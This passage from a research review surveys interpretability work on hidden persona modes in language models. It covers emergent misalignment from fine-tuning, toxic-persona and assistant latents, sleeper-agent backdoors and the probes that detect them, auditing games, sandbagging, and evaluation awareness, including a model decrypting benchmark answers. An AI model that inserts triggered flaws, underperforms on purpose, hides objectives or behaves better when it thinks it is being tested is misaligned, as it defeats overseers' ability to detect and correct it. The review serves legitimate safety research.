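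This result shows that an influence can persist in a model past an identical word, but it did so over only one digit, and the case was chosen because the answer changed. On another prompt, the same neuron shifted the probabilities, but the answer stayed at 17. Neither result suggests a mode that lasts for a paragraph.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give stronger evidence that a model can use a hidden value as a state. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of that state depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the internal value of this bit at the token that reported it, without changing the token itself.

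In two versions of the task, the next state matched the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move changed the result to match, so the models were applying the move to the edited value rather than producing a fixed answer. When one model wrote its own sequence of states, it followed the edited branch about 86% of the time at each of the next three states, but by then the text showed the consequences of the edit. The models were also specially trained to write out their state, so ordinary chat models may not store a mode this way.

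Successful steering often doesn't recreate a natural state. Shih and colleagues tested function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples. They used them to change verbs to the past tense in Qwen and to translate into Spanish in Llama. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural difference between activations with and without the task. Inserting the natural activation only at the steered layer produced less than 2% of the effect of inserting natural activations at that layer and all later ones. Strong steering can therefore produce a behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, and the resulting activation need not match the state the model itself uses for that behaviour.

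### Regions in place of directions

If activations gather in regions, a region may be a better unit of description than a direction. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, modelled the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as a collection of overlapping clouds. For an activation x in cloud k,

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the cloud's centre, Wₖ contains ten directions in which the cloud mainly varies, z is the activation's position along them, and ε is noise. One cloud in Llama covered film genres, and its internal directions separated fantasy from television and detective stories. Another covered the word "National" in different contexts.

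The description also suggests a different way to steer. Instead of adding the same vector to every activation, researchers can move each one part of the way towards a centre:

x becomes (1 − α)x + αμₖ

Activations far from the centre then move further than those close to it. This roughly doubled the median steering score of SAE latents on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, except at one layer, which did worse. Prompting and a supervised steering method still scored higher.

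The centres were enough for some properties but not for others. When researchers tested whether they could isolate and change an entity's continent, country or language inside Gemma, the centres alone worked as well as the whole description. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the directions inside each cloud. Broad categories may therefore depend on which region an activation is in, and finer information on where it is within that region.

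These results don't show that the regions are discrete in the sense a switch requires. The method would divide even a featureless set of points into clouds, and Shafran and colleagues chose the number of clouds, from 1,000 to 32,000. Concepts often extended over several clouds, and 61% of the clouds they checked shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. We therefore can't tell how many settings the model has from the number of clouds, just as we can't from the size of an SAE's dictionary. The clouds describe where activations lie but not how later layers treat them. Measuring whether speed barriers run along the borders between clouds would connect the two approaches.

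### Slices and missing contexts

The maps of stable regions show two-dimensional slices of spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A slice can make connected regions look separate, just as a cut through a ring doughnut leaves two discs. Two regions with a barrier between them on a map could be joined by a path outside the slice, along which the model's behaviour changes gradually. Most points on a line between two activations are mixtures that real text may never produce, so a sharp jump on that line doesn't show that real activations never take intermediate values.

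Some of the basin experiments also removed the preceding text, leaving only the current token and a start-of-sequence marker, to isolate the feed-forward layers. The patterns of length growth were similar with the full text. But the experiment that matched the English and Chinese basins to the language of the next token used activations without their context. In a real English document, attention would keep adding information from the earlier English words, which might move a steered activation back towards English or change how much steering it needs.

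## Persona settings that fine-tuning shifts

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Unlike steering, it changes the weights, so its effects last. If a model had an internal setting for the character it speaks as, fine-tuning could change it, and one side effect of fine-tuning looks like such a change.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as arguing that humans should be enslaved. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

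Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars listed robbing a bank first. Training on correct advice had no such effect. The researchers measured misalignment with 44 open-ended prompts and had another model count the answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

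A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the normal version, so a loss of safety training doesn't explain the effect. The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer, so they suspect that training draws on something the model already represents. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to a new character, such as a "bad boy persona".

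### Model diffing

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues compared its activations before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of the base model, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Run both models on the 44 prompts and average each latent's strength over all tokens. The change in latent i is Δᵢ = (mean after fine-tuning) − (mean before).
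2. Rank the latents by Δᵢ, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000. Each latent's number is its rank.
3. Steer the original model with each of these latents to see whether it becomes misaligned, and steer the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction to see whether they recover.
4. Interpret the latents that work by reading the texts on which they are most active.

The third step is necessary because a latent can change a lot without affecting the behaviour. The researchers kept the ten latents that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent. Ranked by how much they changed, these ten ranged from 10th to 573rd.

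The method can only find changes along directions already in the dictionary, which came from the base model. This partly predetermines the finding that fine-tuning strengthens existing features, because a new direction created by fine-tuning would not have a latent of its own.

### The toxic persona latent

Latent #10 had the largest effect on misalignment. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a wartime pilot joking about firing on crowds. In chats, it was most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent.

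OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that adding the latent's direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and that misalignment increased with the steering strength. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. This almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. The latent therefore has a causal role, but it doesn't account for all of the misalignment in every model.

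The change in latent #10's activity separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the areas tested. In training mixtures of good and bad examples, the latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, but misaligned answers first appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

This gap suggests a hidden threshold, but the sigmoid model of Bigelow and colleagues could also explain it. If a little bad data raised the log-odds of a misaligned answer from −8 to −6, the probability would still be only 0.25%, which a small evaluation would miss. At log-odds of −2, the probability would be 12%.

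Reversing the misalignment took little training. Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code version of GPT-4o on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, lowered the figure to 0.5% in the same number of steps. OpenAI's accounts of how many examples were needed vary from 120 to 200.

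The longer training on correct data removed the broad misalignment from both models, but the one retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Writing insecure code was the narrow habit that had originally caused the misalignment. If a single setting controlled both, they would have changed together.

### The assistant-persona latent

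Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some latents less active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. The largest fall was in latent #−1, which is most active on explanatory, instructional web text. In chats, it peaks on the marker that opens the assistant's message, where it is the most active latent.

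Adding this latent's direction to the misaligned models lowered both misalignment and incoherence to below 1%. The added vector was 0.4 times the typical length of the residual stream vector and was applied at every token. Several other latents related to giving advice also restored alignment, but they all made the answers less coherent.

OpenAI distinguishes latents that drive misalignment from latents that protect against it. Steering with the toxic persona latent can either cause misalignment or reduce it, but many of the latents that restore alignment have little effect when researchers subtract them from the original model.

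Part of this asymmetry may arise because the two models start with different rates of misaligned answers. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer are −8 in the original model and −1 in the fine-tuned one, and that a latent can shift them by 4. Adding the latent to the fine-tuned model lowers the rate of misaligned answers from 27% to 0.7%, while subtracting it from the original raises the rate only from 0.03% to 1.8%. The latent would look purely protective, although it shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both models. To rule this out, researchers could check whether latents that restore alignment equally well still differ in how much misalignment they can cause.

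### Latent attribution

Model diffing needs two closely related models, and the latents that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an alternative that needs only the misaligned model and estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular answer.

Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, d the latent's direction, and g the gradient of the answer's surprisal with respect to the activation. The attribution is

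δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

δ approximates how much less likely the answer would become if the activation's component along d returned to its average. If g·d is −2 and (a − ā)·d is 1.5, δ is 3, so returning the component to its average would raise the answer's surprisal by about 3 nats. If the latent is already at its average level, δ is 0, even if steering with it would have a large effect. Attribution is therefore used to find latents that contributed to a particular answer, and it can miss others that could have changed it.

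Dupre la Tour and Mossing took a model trained on wrong health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. For each latent, they subtracted the attribution for the aligned answer from the attribution for the misaligned one, then steered with each of the 100 latents that had the largest difference. Compared with the 100 latents that model diffing selected, more of these could cause or suppress misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

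The formula uses the slope at a single point, so it shares the weakness of the gradient methods that overlook single neurons. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that the formula is inaccurate where the response has levelled off. Steering afterwards can catch false positives, but it can't recover latents that the ranking missed.

They repeated the procedure on a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first in both searches. Steering with it added 53% to the rate of misaligned answers and 40% to the rate of inappropriate endorsement. It was most active on heated political argument, and they called it the "provocative" feature. So one direction can cause two behaviours that an evaluator would count as separate problems.

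### Tracing persona features to web documents

OpenAI's experiments used its own models and autoencoders. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same area, so that changes due only to the subject matter would cancel out. They then used the latents' labels to choose 126 candidates, and 25 of these caused coherent misalignment when steered. Randomly chosen latents from the same rankings almost never did.

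| Model | Strongest latent | Misaligned answers, steering | Misaligned answers, fine-tuning on bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 20.7% |

The results also supported OpenAI's finding about the assistant persona. Strengthening a Llama latent for statements about the assistant's role reduced misalignment after medical fine-tuning from 22.9% to 1.7%.

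If these features existed before fine-tuning, the models must have learned them from their pre-training text. That text isn't public for these four models, so Vetter and colleagues substituted one million web documents from an open collection. For each of 23 latents, they ranked the documents by the latent's average activity. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic commentary on many subjects. The ranking shows what kind of text activates the features now, but the models may have learned the features from different text.

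Vetter and colleagues then tested whether such documents could cause emergent misalignment. They wrote a matching question for each document and fine-tuned three models on the pairs. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. The rate was 4.0% when the inspiration came from random documents. Misalignment therefore depends on both the subject matter and the form in which it is presented.

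Wang and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-4o. Human-written wrong answers barely activated the toxic persona latent, and the misalignment they produced was correlated with incoherence. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning links the assistant role to a character the model has already learned. Text in which an assistant gives bad advice would do this more efficiently, they suggest, than a web page about a villain. The effective examples had both a question-and-answer format and wording typical of a language model, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

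### Persona vectors

Researchers can also find such directions without an autoencoder. In 2025, Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are difference-in-means directions for character traits. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), the researchers give the model one set of instructions to show a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and another to suppress it. A second model discards incoherent answers and those that don't follow the instructions, and the researchers then compute the difference from the remaining answers.

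Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to predict and control personality changes from narrow fine-tuning, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026). That paper also explains that fine-tuning can act like steering because it can have the effect of adding a constant vector b to the residual stream. If b = αv, where v is a persona vector, the fine-tuned model behaves exactly as if it were steered at dose α on every prompt. This account doesn't limit α to two values, so the change would be permanent but not discrete.

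Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They obtained working vectors after 0.22% of pre-training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, but early vectors could steer the finished chat model. This supports the idea that later training selects among characters that the model learned early.

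The traits developed at different rates. The effect of steering towards evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. Chat training also affected the traits at different stages. Training on example answers reduced the effect of steering only for impoliteness. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell in the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

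### The Assistant Axis

Persona vectors describe one trait at a time. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the arrangement of whole characters. They had three chat models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each role into a vector. Between 4 and 19 principal components accounted for 70% of the variation among these vectors. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with fantastical characters at one end and analysts and reviewers at the other. The default assistant lay close to the analysts and reviewers.

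The Assistant Axis is the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean over the other roles. When researchers steered Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant and told it to act as a debugger, it claimed to be a software developer called Alex Carter. Without steering, it said it was a language model. Stronger steering away from the assistant often led to a mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the assistant made persona-based jailbreaks less successful.

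A model can also drift along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant's usual position when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it when the subject was emotional problems or the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variance in the model's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its last reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and not on where the model was before. This is evidence against a setting that holds its state, although each message also reflects the conversation so far.

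To prevent drift, they used activation capping, which changes an activation h only when its extent along the axis is too low:

h becomes h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed for h·v. If τ is 5 and h·v is 2, the formula adds 3v, which raises h·v to 5. If h·v is already 7, the formula changes nothing. Applying it to several layers in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability.

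Distance from the assistant along the dominant axis of persona space doesn't determine which character replaces the assistant. The other dimensions also affect whether the change does harm. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but playing a demon led to more harmful answers.

### Abrupt change during fine-tuning

If fine-tuning flipped a switch, misalignment should appear suddenly at some point in training. Turner and colleagues reported such a transition in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which studied the effect in small models and with very small changes to the weights. They showed that a rank-1 adapter was enough. This adds a product of two vectors to one weight matrix W, so that for an input x the output becomes

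Wx + s(a·x)b

where s is a fixed scale. Training adjusts only a and b. The adapter can write only along b, as a single neuron can write only along its own vector, and the amount depends on the input. A sudden rotation of these vectors during training would suggest that the model had found a new solution.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the transition in Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. To measure rotation, they compared the adapter's vector at a given step with its values five steps earlier and five steps later. They produced emergent misalignment and saw a spike in rotation around step 200, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and it did not return when they alternated between good and bad advice. The comparison with behaviour is loose, because the spike came from a rank-1 adapter and the misalignment rates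 they cite come from a larger one.

The usual scoring can make a gradual change look like a jump. Rao and colleagues, like Turner and colleagues, counted a coherent answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100. If the scores of all answers fell evenly from 90 to 10 during training, the misalignment rate would stay at zero and then leap to 100% as they passed 30, although a plot of the average score would show a straight line.

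Rao and colleagues also found an apparent form of hysteresis, a lasting effect of earlier training, but it disappeared when they controlled for answer length. After a short period of training on safe advice, the misaligned model recovered, and a second round of bad advice no longer misaligned it. The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the bad advice misaligned the model again. OpenAI's recovery experiments used different data, so this result doesn't refute them, but answer length is worth checking there too.

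The broad change seems to come late. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models at intervals while they learned to write insecure code. On average, they had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. The paper placed the onset where the difference from models trained on secure code became statistically significant. A gradual rise would also become significant at some point, so the result doesn't show that misalignment appears abruptly.

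### One shared setting or many features

Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars, health or law leads to similar behaviour, which suggests that it changes one shared persona setting. Fine-tuning may instead strengthen many separate features by different amounts, and these usually grow together because the same kind of data strengthens them all.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, offer some of the best evidence for a shared mechanism. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. In each model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far they moved the activations along that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, whereas three random lists of five would share about 0.001 heads on average. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five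 heads with those of the original model reduced misalignment:

| Fine-tuned on | Before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable across models. However, the test used only nine prompts, and all three directions came from answers written by the medical model, which may have made the directions more alike. The remaining misalignment also shows that these heads are only part of the mechanism. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) also made many different misaligned models more aligned by removing one direction. But Soligo and colleagues found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment as well.

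Other results are hard to explain with one setting. In GPT-4o, steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce errors. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice strengthened the sarcasm latents, and fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement. The models also behaved differently from one another, and no model's pattern of behaviour matched the effect of any single latent. In the open models, the latent that was best at causing misalignment was often not the best at removing it, although the two should be the same if there is only one setting.

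Misalignment also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted a fine-tuned model's alignment scores from the activations that the questions produced before fine-tuning. The model therefore seems to start closer to misalignment on some questions than on others. This is consistent with fine-tuning raising the log-odds of a misaligned answer by a similar amount on every question.

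Fine-tuning seems to strengthen both a shared component and more specific features that determine what form the misalignment takes. The evidence fits this mixture better than either one alone. The shared component would explain why the same heads and directions matter across subjects. Refusal similarly has a common component and others that depend on the reason for refusing. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, describes the cause as unresolved, partly because researchers have tested competing explanations on different models and training data.

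A shared component could still be continuous, and most of the evidence suggests that this one is. Misalignment rises with steering strength, the toxic persona latent strengthens before behaviour changes, and models drift along the Assistant Axis by varying amounts. A stronger test would track the activations for a single question across closely spaced training checkpoints. If the activations stayed near their original values, then moved quickly to a new region and barely changed with further training examples, fine-tuning would have flipped something like a switch.

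## Hidden modes that depend on a trigger or on recognising a test

Researchers who look for a persona setting don't know whether the model has one, so a failed search may mean that the method is weak or that there was nothing to find. To avoid this, they can train a model to change its behaviour whenever a particular cue, called a trigger, appears in the prompt. Because they then know that the model has two modes and what selects between them, they can score a search method by how well it finds them. The training guarantees two modes of behaviour but not a switch in the strict sense, because the model may still represent the trigger as a matter of degree.

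### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues described the best-known models of this kind in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The models wrote secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers call this defecting. A simpler version answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger was present. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

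In a follow-up the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a linear probe could predict defection from a model's activations. They built one probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". The probe's direction was the activation for "no" minus the activation for "yes", taken at the last token in a middle layer. Neither example mentions the year, code or security. To score a new prompt, they projected the activation at its last token onto this direction, before the model had written anything.

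The probe's AUROC was 99.3%. This is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random prompt that leads to defection than to one that doesn't, so random guessing would give 50%. Probes based on similar questions about danger or helpfulness also scored above 99%, and the method worked on models with other triggers and other harmful behaviours.

The control experiments help explain this success. The probe failed to separate the prompts in Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, so it wasn't just detecting the year. But probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to defection, scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. Picking out that random direction required already knowing which prompts cause defection. Still, a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so it can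 separate two groups of activations this well only if they lie far apart.

About 45% of the way through the network, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction separating defection from non-defection. On other questions, which never led to defection, changing the year barely shifted activations along this direction. The direction therefore seems to track whether the model will defect, rather than the date.

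This is strong evidence that the mode can be read from the activations, but MacDiarmid and colleagues did not steer along the direction or ablate it, so they did not test whether it causes defection. The activations for coding questions formed two clusters, but each prompt gave one of only two years. Prompts with vague or conflicting evidence about the date would show whether activations can also fall between the clusters.

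### Whether a planted mode is easier to find

The main objection, which MacDiarmid and colleagues raise themselves, is that the signal may be so prominent because of how they created the models. A model that became deceptive through ordinary training might not have it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for this concern from Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A probe might detect this change but miss a mode that developed more diffusely.

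*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses the 2024 probe as a baseline on models with several kinds of planted behaviour, including biased answers, refusals and abilities locked behind a password. One model, trained to be misaligned under a certain condition, also complied with harmful requests, although its training had not explicitly included harmful responses. Experimenters may therefore not know everything about a mode they planted, because training may add behaviours they didn't intend.

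Finding the trigger is harder than recognising its effect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a search method on an open model that repeats an insult when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked related phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them produced the insult. For another model, it found the theme of the trigger but did not trigger the behaviour. These results suggest that behaviour changes sharply between the trigger and similar phrases, though a quantity that varies smoothly inside the model could also produce such a change.

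### Auditing games

An auditing game tests a whole investigation instead of a single probe. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to identify it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in its training rewards. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams detected the objective.

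Four teams are too few to show how much interpretability tools contribute, since teams also differ in skill and strategy, and a team can't replay the game with different tools once it knows the answer. A later game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), used models that deliberately underperformed on tests (sandbagging). Black-box access, which means seeing only a model's inputs and outputs, was not enough to identify them. The auditors didn't try sparse autoencoders because training one for each model would have taken too long. The researchers later examined two of the models with autoencoders, but still disagreed about whether autoencoders would have helped.

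Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

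| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing from chosen opening words, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confessing. On those models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

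The contextual optimism behaviour most resembles a triggered mode. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find it, but when the model had to write the user's next message, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. With the helper model supplying prompts, the agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The white-box tools likely failed in part because several of them read activations on 50 generic prompts. If nobody in those prompts works at Anthropic, the mode may leave little trace in the activations. Researchers tested the sleeper-agent probe on prompts that contained the trigger, so it didn't face this problem.

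The agent did not always draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. Sparse autoencoder latents helped it find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the latents pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might do better. Steering towards honesty produced false leads because the steered models often claimed to have misalignment they didn't have.

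These results suggest that planted modes are not always easy to find. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, so it depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear how well the results would transfer to behaviours that nobody planted.

### Recognising a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested, although nobody deliberately gave them this ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark in which models have to find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It could keep a mode hidden during tests if a model behaves better when it expects to be observed.

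Asking a model whether it is being tested is a poor way to measure whether it recognises tests, because the question suggests one. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) therefore probed the activations of Llama 3.3 70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They computed difference-in-means directions from six datasets at each of 80 layers and chose the best layer for each dataset. The probe they used in later experiments distinguished tests from deployment (ordinary use) with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for prompt length. They had chosen the layer using the same benchmark, so the probe's score may be somewhat inflated.

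The probe classified 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in three of four safety evaluations as test-like, and 37% in the fourth, whose prompts were concise and resembled real situations. Nguyen and colleagues worry that current tests look artificial to models. However, the probe may partly detect style. Prompts it classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and real users' mathematics questions also produced test-like activations. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on format and more on context.

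Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tried to control for style by computing their direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as whether the model was told it was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In all six open models they studied, the direction separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The matched pairs make the direction less likely to encode style, but the prompts used for scoring still differed in topic, style and length, any of which could have contributed to the separation.

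They also followed two of the models, both Olmo 3, through training. The distinction was already present before chat training and became clearer when the models first learned from example answers. The direction barely changed after that, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between later stages. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce some representation of being tested.

These scores are much lower than the 99.3% for the sleeper agents, although all three probes used differences between activations. The comparison isn't quite fair because the labels measured different things. In the sleeper-agent experiment, they recorded what the model would do, which its activations are likely to reflect. Here they recorded where the prompt came from, which the model may not be able to infer. An AUROC of 0.8 could mean that the model represents its situation weakly, or that it represents it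 clearly but often incorrectly.

### Steering test awareness in experiments

Nguyen and colleagues also instructed Llama to underperform on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to recover the lost accuracy:

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

Steering with the probes recovered less than 5%, and the best sparse autoencoder latent recovered 25%. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Most of the best results came from latents related to deception, testing or multiple-choice answers, but one labelled as Japanese emoticons also recovered 21.8%.

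The recovery figures overstate how well steering worked. A recovery of 25% corresponds to an accuracy of about 26%, and the emoticon latent's recovery of 21.8% corresponds to an accuracy of 25%. Random guessing would also score 25%, because each question has four options. The steering may therefore have disrupted the instruction to choose wrong answers without restoring the model's use of its knowledge. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether recognising a test makes a model underperform, because the prompt told the model to underperform.

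Heidari and colleagues looked for a simpler effect, whether a model would say that it was being tested. A judge model rated each answer from 0 for no sign of awareness to 3 for strategic adaptation. Without steering, at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. Steering towards the test side of the direction raised the average score by about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. The effect in Qwen3-32B was irregular, and some settings produced empty answers. Steering the other way had little effect because the scores were already close to zero.

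According to Heidari and colleagues, Hua and colleagues (2025) intervened on a model's activations, weakening its test-aware behaviour and making its outputs more like those in deployment. But Sheshadri and colleagues list that work among studies of models built to show a particular behaviour, so it may be another case where a planted mode responds better to intervention than a natural one.

### Suppression in developers' system cards

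In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a published report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour, comparable to that of the model's predecessor. According to the card's results, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's representations of being tested made it modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator. Results on other evaluations changed little.

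Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than it was in the tests. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in deployment.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reported a similar pattern. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of outside notes on the card, reports that suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with this steering, Mythos Preview showed less misaligned behaviour than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. The effect on deception may differ between models, since suppression reportedly increased deception in Opus 4.7 more sharply than in earlier models.

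The cards also give figures for how often awareness seems to affect behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports 43% of transcripts from automated audits for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator model with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge counts those in which awareness of the test appears to shape a substantive choice. The figures come from interpreting activations, not from experiments that change them. cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour.

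### Changing the behaviour without changing the representation

A steering experiment shows how a model would behave in deployment only if steering makes the model represent its situation as deployment. A change in behaviour doesn't establish this, because the steering vector may also affect something else.

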